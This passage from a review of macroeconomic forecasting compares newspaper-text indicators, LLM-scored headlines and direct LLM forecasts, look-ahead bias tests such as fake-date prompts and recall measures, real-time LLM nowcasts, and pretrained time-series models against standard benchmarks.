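where x(t) is either a newspaper measure or a survey index. Because the competing equations differ only in x(t), any gap between them comes from the indicator. The newspaper did about as well as the surveys across the twelve series and better for industrial production, consumer prices and the DAX. A topic on "economic crisis" gave the best forecasts of industrial production. By comparison, the company announcements in the German backtest did not improve on past values for production one month ahead.

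They also forecast whether Germany will be in recession one, three and six months ahead. They score each forecast by twice the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a recession month and 0 otherwise. Their newspaper indicator ranked third among 15 variables, ahead of the Ifo and OECD indices and slightly behind the DAX and an index of total share prices. This supports the objection that share prices already contain much of what a forecaster could get from text. The comparison doesn't show whether the newspaper indicator improves a forecast that already uses the DAX.

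The newspaper indicator also benefited somewhat from hindsight. It combines seven topics that Berger and Wintter chose because they track Germany's recessions, including the one in 2020, which is part of the test period. One of the seven is about the internet and tracks the boom and bust around 2000. Berger and Wintter picked the "economic crisis" topic because its history suggested high predictive power and strongly reflected the pandemic. A forecaster in 2005 could have fitted the same topic model but could not have known which topics would track the next two recessions.

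Other European research also suggests that newspaper text helps predict GDP at short horizons. Berger and Wintter cite Barbaglia and colleagues, who found that newspaper indicators were significant predictors of GDP in five European countries, and Ashwin and colleagues, who used fifteen European newspapers to improve forecasts of euro-area GDP.

### Crises and calm years

Text tends to improve forecasts most when the economy changes direction quickly. In the Dow Jones study, the news forecasts of consumption and GDP were more accurate than the FRED-MD forecasts during and after the 2008–2009 recession. The same was true, less clearly, for consumption in 2001. Newspapers report a bank failure the next day, while its effect on spending appears in the statistics weeks later. Isler notes that, for euro-area GDP too, newspaper sentiment helped most with current-quarter estimates during crises.

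But the consumption forecasts from news were already ahead before 2008, and the investment forecasts from FRED-MD improved on the news both before and after the crisis. Adämmer and colleagues separate the two effects more clearly. Their gains over a simple AR1 model were largest in the Great Recession and the pandemic, but their gains from adding news to FRED-MD came at various times in the 22 years, not only in short episodes. Much of the apparent crisis gain from text may therefore come from having any timely monthly data.

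At a horizon of eight quarters, the news has no timing advantage over the official figures. To predict the crisis, it would have to contain signs of it two years in advance.

### What a random-walk benchmark hides

A forecast can look much better than a random walk, which predicts no change, without containing any information about the future. The no-change forecast was hard to beat for unemployment, but it is often poor for growth rates, and we can calculate how poor with simple algebra.

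Let g(t) be growth in quarter t, with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between growth in two quarters that are h quarters apart. The no-change forecast for quarter t+h is g(t). Its mean squared error is

average of [g(t+h) − g(t)]² = 2σ²·(1 − ρ)

The historical mean has a mean squared error of σ², ignoring the small error in estimating the mean. Dividing one by the other and taking the square root gives

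relative RMSE of the historical mean = 1 / √[2·(1 − ρ)]

If growth is uncorrelated over time, ρ is 0 and the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The no-change forecast does badly because it carries over whatever was unusual about the latest quarter, so its error includes the random variation of two quarters instead of one. Always predicting average growth therefore gives a 29 percent improvement over the no-change forecast without any skill at predicting when growth will be high or low.

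| Correlation ρ | Relative RMSE of the historical mean |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 |

The no-change forecast is the better of the two only if ρ is above one half, which is common for levels such as the unemployment rate and rare for quarterly GDP growth.

The Dow Jones study shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Two quarters ahead, its best news forecasts of GDP growth had 22 percent less error than a benchmark that Ellingsen and colleagues describe as a constant growth rate and label a random walk, but only 3 percent less than the AR model. Oddly, the constant-growth benchmark's error relative to the AR model rises by about 40 percent between forecasts made in the second month of a quarter and those made in the third, when the forecaster has more data.

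### Canadian growth and inflation eight quarters ahead

*Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* is the only one of the five studies that tests forecasts beyond four quarters. It uses more than 50,000 Canadian newspaper articles about monetary policy to forecast real GDP growth and consumer price inflation one, two, four, six and eight quarters ahead. The test period runs from the first quarter of 2003 to the third quarter of 2023. The predictors are the shares of 20 topics, also split by tense, tone and how uncertain the language is. The methods range from ridge regression to a neural network with three hidden layers.

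The study reports errors relative to a "random walk" without defining it. The term could mean that growth stays at its latest rate, that the level of GDP or prices stays at its latest value (so growth is zero), or that the level rises at its average rate.

The third reading would make the results extraordinary. A ratio of 0.71 to the historical mean would mean that newspaper articles explain half the variance of quarterly GDP growth two years ahead, whereas Galbraith and Tkacz found that the best forecasts of US GDP growth were informative for only one quarter. On the second reading, the benchmark always forecasts zero, so its error should be about the same at every horizon. The large swings in the inflation results would then have to come from the text models. The first reading is the most plausible and fits the numbers well.

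Each range in the table covers all ten models. The last two columns use the formula above to give the correlation ρ at which the historical mean alone would do exactly as well as the study's combination of all its models.

| Quarters ahead | GDP growth: relative RMSE | Inflation: relative RMSE | ρ for GDP growth | ρ for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.74–0.93 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
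| 2 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.61–0.65 | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.96–1.06 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

For GDP, the required correlations are all close to zero, about what one would expect for quarterly growth rates several quarters apart. If the benchmark is the no-change forecast of growth, the historical mean would probably have matched the newspaper models at four to eight quarters. That would also explain why ten very different methods score so similarly, since at these horizons they would all be forecasting close to average growth.

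The larger gain one quarter ahead may come from the pandemic collapse and rebound of 2020. As a rough approximation, suppose growth equals its average in every quarter except two, one 10 points below it and the next 10 points above. The historical mean misses by 10 points twice, so its squared errors add up to 200. A no-change forecast made one quarter ahead misses by 10, 20 and then 10 points, for a total of 600. The historical mean's RMSE relative to the no-change forecast is the square root of a third, or 0.58. Two or more quarters ahead, the no-change forecast's squared errors add up to 400, and the ratio is 0.71 again. The one-quarter gains for GDP are about a third, but none is significant even at the 10 percent level, which also suggests that a few quarters produced most of them.

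For inflation, text does very well against the benchmark at two quarters, has no advantage at four, does well again at six and is only slightly better at eight. A signal in the news is unlikely to vanish after a year and return six months later, but a seasonal pattern in prices would have this effect. If prices regularly rise faster in spring than in autumn, the latest quarter is a good guide to the same season a year or two later and a bad guide to the opposite one. The no-change forecast would then be weak at two and six quarters and strong at four and eight, as the implied correlations in the table suggest. The study's description of its forecasts doesn't mention seasonal adjustment.

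Every text model also includes past values of the series it forecasts. A model can learn average growth and a seasonal pattern from those values and beat the random walk comfortably without using the news text. The study names an AR model as its second benchmark, but its tables give only the ratios to the random walk.

Comparisons between the study's own sets of predictors avoid this problem because they all use the same benchmark. Splitting the topics by tense alone brought little improvement, while splitting them by tense and either tone or uncertainty gave the largest gains. In the models the study examined at the two-quarter horizon, topics linked to uncertain language were often among the most important predictors. This is consistent with Adämmer and colleagues' view that how newspapers write about a subject adds information beyond how much they write about it. These results are some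 evidence that the articles contain useful information, but the importance rankings cover only the two-quarter horizon and do not show that any of this information remains useful eight quarters ahead.

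## Language models as readers and forecasters

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous collection of text to predict the next word. Forecasters can have one score text for use in an ordinary regression, as ChatGPT did with the earnings calls, or they can put the latest figures in a prompt, perhaps with some news, and ask the model for a forecast.

The score a language model gives to news text has no natural scale, so a regression on past data must still estimate how much unemployment tends to follow a month of bad headlines. A direct forecast from the model needs no such regression, which helps when only 52 quarters of data are available. But both uses depend on the model's training text, which in tests on past dates usually includes accounts of what happened next.

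### Headlines scored by ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, gave GPT-3.5 84,535 front-page headlines and alerts from the Wall Street Journal, covering 1996 to 2022. They asked it whether each item meant that the stock market would go up, go down, or that the effect was unknown. GPT-3.5 labeled 15,034 items good (up), 10,613 bad (down) and the rest unknown. They then computed the monthly shares of good and bad news and regressed eight economic and financial measures for the next period on each share separately. They did the same with DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of the variation in four of the eight measures that each share explains.

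| Next period's figure | Bad news, ChatGPT | Bad news, DeepSeek | Good news, ChatGPT | Good news, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production growth | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Payroll growth | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Real GDP growth | 10.7 | 13.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Recession probability | 15.1 | 20.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is better at finding news about economic fundamentals, while DeepSeek mostly picks up investors' mood. The good-news results fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek's bad-news share explained more than ChatGPT's for all eight measures. Bad news is also more useful than good news for forecasting a recession.

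These regressions leave out the past values of the series, so they can't show whether the headlines improve on an AR model. The recession probability, for example, changes slowly, so headlines that only described the current month would still predict next month's probability fairly well.

The Gaidar Institute, an economic research institute in Moscow, reported in July 2026 that it had similarly used news to forecast Russian industrial production. Its researchers compared a small Russian-language model that scores tone, the larger Llama 3.1, and a version of DeepSeek that also retrieved related articles and central bank press releases for each news item. News indices improved the forecasts in most industries and lowered the average error to 4.41 percentage points. The institute's announcement doesn't give the error without news, so the size of the gain is unclear.

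Among industries, news improved forecasts most for machinery, metals, and rubber and plastic products, which depend on foreign supplies and react quickly when sanctions or transport problems interrupt them. It brought no significant improvement for petroleum products and chemicals, where contracts and long production cycles keep output steady. So news seems to help by reporting disruptions before they appear in the statistics, an advantage that lasts a few months at most.

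### How hindsight enters a backtest

Researchers can keep later data out of an ordinary regression by fitting it only to earlier dates. They can't do this with a language model whose developer has already trained it on text from the whole period. If the training text runs to 2024, a "forecast" for 2009 comes from a model trained on many accounts of the financial crisis. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2008 does not remove that text's influence on its parameters.

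The resulting look-ahead bias is especially misleading at long horizons. Suppose a model has no forecasting ability but can reproduce past German unemployment rates with a typical error of 0.3 points. That error is the same whether the tester calls the answer a one-month or a 24-month forecast. The AR benchmark in the German study had an error of 0.07 points at one month, and a no-change forecast has an error of about 1.2 points at 24 months. The model's relative RMSE would therefore be about 4 at one month and 0.25 at 24 months, so it would wrongly appear to be a good long-term forecaster.

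Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) describe a second problem, which they call context bias, in the Bank of Russia study *Fake Date Tests*. A model asked to forecast from May 2021 can draw on thousands of articles in its training text about the pandemic, vaccines and government spending up to that month. The training text will contain nothing comparable about the months before a real forecast in 2027. A backtest could therefore overstate the model's accuracy even if the model used nothing from after the forecast date. Web searches can supply some of the missing context, but a search made today for a past date may return pages written later.

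Many published tests rely on instructing the language model to ignore information from after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev cite as an example Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici's 2024 study, in which a language model forecast inflation with lower errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. That result may be right, but a model that had seen the later inflation data in training would also have lower errors.

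### Changing the date in the prompt

The fake date tests check whether the model follows this instruction. Eliseev and Seleznev give a model the same economic figures with their true date and again with a date far in the future. If the model used only the figures and general economic knowledge from before the cutoff, the two sets of forecasts should be similar. The table shows the dates for one example in which every prompt gives a US central bank interest rate of 3.0 percent, GDP growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent.

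| Prompt | Use no knowledge after | "Today" | Date to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test I, true date | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2005 | 15 May 2006 |
| Test I, fake date | 15 May 2002 | 15 February 2030 | 15 February 2031 |
| Test II, true date | 15 May 2005 | 15 May 2005 | 15 May 2006 |
| Test II, fake date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 | 15 February 2031 |

Test I sets the cutoff three years before the true date, so the model should have no recent context for either date. A difference in this test points to look-ahead bias. Test II uses the normal cutoff, so a difference could come from either bias.

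They tested three open models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on the US interest rate, inflation and GDP growth one year ahead. The 80 quarterly forecast dates run from May 2005 to February 2025. For each date they drew 100 forecasts with the true date and 100 with a fake one, a total of 144,000 forecasts per test. They compared the two distributions with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the forecasts between the two groups to estimate how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

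All three models failed both tests for all three variables. In Test I, the p-values were at most 0.00008, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates. The gaps were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008 (an interest rate of 1 percent, GDP growth of 0.8 percent and inflation of 3.7 percent), all the models gave lower forecasts with the true date than with the fake one. Their explanations mostly described the start of a recession when the prompt was dated 2008, and raised more concerns about inflation when the same figures were dated 2030.

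The models' explanations are not a reliable check. Kimi-K2's explanations often referred openly to events after the cutoff, such as stress in the financial system. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations usually relied on the very low interest rate, which seems economically reasonable, but they reached a different conclusion from the same rate in 2030. In Test II, Qwen3's inflation forecast from August 2008 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009", which had not happened yet.

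A model could also fail the test because its answers depend on the date for some harmless reason. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the fake date up to 2035 with a cutoff of August 2025. The forecasts shifted somewhat, and some of Qwen3's GDP forecasts depended on the month of the year. Most of these shifts were much smaller than the gaps between forecasts made with true and fake dates. A few exceptions, such as Qwen3's forecasts from February 2025, could be false alarms.

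The tests cover one prompt wording, three non-reasoning models and a one-year horizon, and they don't measure how much hindsight improves accuracy. A model could fail these tests badly and still forecast new events well, but its backtest would not be evidence of that.

### Measuring recall

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure the problem directly by asking the model about the outcome without giving it any news. For share prices, the prompt contains only the company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before it produces a word, a language model assigns each possible word a probability, and Gao and colleagues add two of these together:

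L = P(up) + P(down)

L, the "lookahead propensity", is close to 1 when the model gives a definite answer and close to 0 when it answers "unknown". Since the prompt has no other information, a high L must come from the training text.

On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318 percent the next day. Given only the name, ticker and date, Llama 3.3 assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. It assigned "up" a probability of 0.97 for Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2020, which rose steeply.

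The training data of this version of Llama ends in December 2023. For both share prices and capital spending, the average L was well above zero in the earlier years and fell to nearly zero in 2024. This is good evidence that L measures what the model absorbed in training.

Gao and colleagues then test whether recall affects forecasts made from text, using the regression

Y = a + b·F + c·L + d·(F × L) + error

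where Y is the outcome and F is the model's forecast from a headline or an earnings call. If d is positive, the forecasts work better for cases in which the model can recall the outcome. For next-day share returns, a one-step improvement in the headline score goes with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. Raising L by one standard deviation adds 0.067 points to that effect, or about a third. For capital spending two quarters ahead, predicted from earnings calls as in earlier work by Jha and colleagues, the increase is about 12 percent, and it is only just significant (t = 2.01).

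Answers to the date-only question, which includes no headline, also predict next-day returns (t = 3.53), but only where L is high. Recall therefore contains information about the outcome, and some of it probably affects the headline scores too. This makes it less likely that the headline scores do well in high-recall cases only because those cases are big news stories, like Kodak's, where any sensible reading of the headline would work.

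After the training cutoff, d is no longer significant in either case. This is weaker evidence than the fall in L itself, because once L is close to zero for every company, the regression has almost no variation from which to estimate d.

Gao and colleagues use the model as a reader in both of their applications, so having a model score text does not by itself rule out leakage from its training data. Chen and colleagues argue that their scores are safe because GPT-3.5 learned the meaning of language rather than how to forecast markets. They point out that GPT-4, which was trained on later text, predicted share returns no better, and that the headline scores still predicted returns in weekly data from October 2021 to December 2023, after GPT-3.5's training ended. These checks are reassuring about share returns, though the weekly test covers only about 80 scored weeks. They don't cover the regressions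 on GDP and industrial production.

A macroeconomic forecaster could easily adapt the date-only question, for example by asking whether German unemployment was higher in May 2010 than in May 2008. The full regression would be harder to run, because there are thousands of companies but only one national unemployment rate per month.

### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to remove names, dates and figures from the text before the model scores it. Gao and colleagues call this a partial remedy because subtler clues remain, and they cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which masking did not prevent recall. The problem is worse when forecasting the whole economy, as with the earnings calls, because text can reveal its year without naming a company. In direct forecasts, the figures themselves can identify the date. For example, an interest rate of 1 percent with inflation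 of 3.7 percent and growth of 0.8 percent points to late 2008. Removing these figures from the prompt leaves the model little to work with.

The second remedy is a model whose training text stops before the test begins. Wang and colleagues used one to read company filings. Only this remedy allows a long backtest at long horizons. For example, a model trained on text up to 2009 can make 24-month forecasts that a tester can score from 2011 on. Training such a model is expensive, especially if each year needs a new one. The largest one Gao and colleagues mention was built by Kelly, Malamud and colleagues. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is still small next to the leading models. A success with such a model would therefore be little evidence of what the best current models can do, and a failure might only reflect the model's size.

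Wang and colleagues warn that even with a dated model, later information can enter through tuning, the scaling of variables, or the dates on which accounting figures are assumed to have become known. The last 24 months of fitting rows still need to be left out, as described for the German backtests.

The third remedy is to make forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. This rules out look-ahead bias, and the forecasts reflect the context the model would really have. For monthly nowcasts the wait is a few weeks. A 24-month forecast made in December 2026 is for December 2028, and one forecast proves very little. Testing three non-overlapping two-year periods would take until December 2032.

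A language model would be long obsolete by the end of a test lasting several years. Eliseev and Seleznev note that the top ten of a popular ranking of language models rarely includes one released more than two months earlier. Such a test would have to evaluate a procedure, such as "use the best model available each month", instead of a particular model.

Using an older model somewhat shortens the wait for outcomes. Llama 3.3's training data ends in December 2023, so its 24-month forecasts can start in January 2024. By November 2026, 11 monthly forecasts have outcomes, though their forecast periods overlap. But Eliseev and Seleznev consider stated training cutoffs unreliable and prefer to count from a model's release. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, so by that rule its first 24-month outcome is for December 2026.

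### Nowcasts in real time

The wait is much shorter for a nowcast, an estimate of a figure for the current or latest period before the statistical office publishes it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the main test of this kind in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3 access to web search and had them estimate 16 US indicators every hour until each official release. The indicators covered November 2025 to March 2026 and included GDP, industrial production, consumer prices, payrolls, unemployment and several housing series.

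The benchmarks were the median forecast of the economists that Bloomberg surveys, nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks, and an automatically chosen time-series model that uses only past values. Zhao and colleagues weight each indicator by how strongly its past surprises moved share prices, and predict the market's reaction to each release from the gap between a model's estimate and the Bloomberg consensus. With C as the sum of squared errors for the consensus and M as the same sum for the model, the score is

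(C − M) / (C + M)

The consensus scores 0 by construction, and GPT-5 tied it with a score of +0.004. The other three language models scored below the consensus, but all except the smaller Qwen3 scored above the time-series model.

The maximum score is 1, but no nowcast could get close to it, because share prices move for many other reasons in the minutes around a release. If the true surprises explained 10 percent of those price moves, a flawless nowcast would score only about 0.05. Tied scores are therefore a weak guide to how close the estimates were.

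The better models beat the consensus on production and housing, where new weekly data arrive before the release, but did worse on consumer demand and inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index for personal consumption accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall. All the models scored close to zero on the labor market.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly one-dollar bets on prediction markets. For GDP, three of the four models earned more than a strategy based on the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, and only the New York Fed's did better. For consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat all the models. GPT-5 made 1,423 bets in its March GDP window, but they all depended on the same published figure, so they count as roughly one observation.

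A later experiment, in July and August 2026, compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored −0.080 alone, −0.055 with a financial-analysis plug-in, and +0.020 as a team that included a researcher and a separate verifier. The team's estimates were much closer to the consensus. Its predicted surprises averaged 0.26 standard units, compared with 0.97 for the model alone and 0.62 for actual surprises. The team also got the direction right 54 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the model alone. The improvement resembles the effect of a penalty in a regression, since small departures from a good benchmark produce smaller errors when they are wrong.

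The models don't seem to have copied the professionals. Their last estimates before a release differed from the consensus by a median of 0.42 standard units, and the gap did not close as the release approached. In April 2026, GPT-5's estimate of March inflation rose from about 2.7 to about 3 percent on a day when a report showed falling gasoline stocks and the central bank published minutes. Taking in news within hours helps a nowcast but has almost no bearing on a figure two years away. The test contains only about five releases of each monthly indicator. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

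### Pretrained time-series models

Some researchers apply the same approach to numbers instead of words. A pretrained time-series model learns general patterns, such as trends, cycles and sudden breaks, from thousands or millions of series, and then forecasts a new one with little or no further fitting. Because it uses past values and no news, it provides a stronger version of the benchmark that forecasts using text would have to improve on.

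These models can suffer from look-ahead bias too, because their training data may include the series they later forecast. They may also have learned from revised figures. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) built a small model, with about one million parameters, that avoids both problems. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series. Then, for each month from 1999 on, they fitted standard econometric models to the US figures as published at that time and trained the model further on new artificial data based largely on those fitted models. This second step takes nine minutes for each month of data.

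The benchmarks are an AR1 model, a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR, a VAR that pulls its many coefficients toward simple default values) and Chronos-2, a general-purpose pretrained model with 120 million parameters. The test covers 123 monthly US series up to December 2024, mostly as growth rates or changes, and leaves out the first half of 2020. The table gives RMSE relative to AR1, and its first three rows show the median across series.

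| Series | Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 123 | BVAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| All 123 | Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| All 123 | MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Employment | MACROCAST | 0.747 | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.900 |
| Industrial production | MACROCAST | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.992 | 1.002 |
| Unemployment rate | MACROCAST | 0.958 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 1.001 |

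At 12 months, MACROCAST still beats AR1 for about three quarters of the series, but the typical gain is half a percent. The gain for employment is 10 percent, while the gains for industrial production and unemployment have disappeared. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on fading predictability for growth rates and changes, so AR1 remains a reasonable benchmark for them a year ahead. MACROCAST could not have been trained on the outcomes and did about as well as Chronos-2, so exposure to them is probably not the main source of Chronos-2's gains.

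Other comparisons also give pretrained models a modest advantage. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guerron-Quintana and others in which Chronos-2 beat a BVAR on average, mostly in crises, when relations between the series change. For German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model only matched good statistical methods when it used one series at a time, but did significantly better when it also used related price series. Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, trained a model of the same general type on real data mixed with millions of simulated histories from an economic theory model. It forecast at least as well as a conventional vector autoregression.

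The ranking of models may change over time. *LGB+* (2026) compares econometric models, machine learning, a pretrained model and the Survey of Professional Forecasters on six quarterly US series. Most models that did well before the pandemic did poorly afterward, and vice versa. Only the survey forecasts were reliable in both periods, except on inflation. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review of these methods, recommends that forecasters with short histories and few variables compare an AR model, a BVAR and a pretrained model to see whether pretraining helps with their own series.

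Tests of either kind of model beyond four quarters are hard to find, though they would be easier to run on the numerical models. Carriero and colleagues trained theirs on horizons of up to 60 periods and have a version for every month since August 1999. They could therefore score about 280 overlapping 24-month forecasts now, without waiting for new data or using models trained on data from the forecast period.
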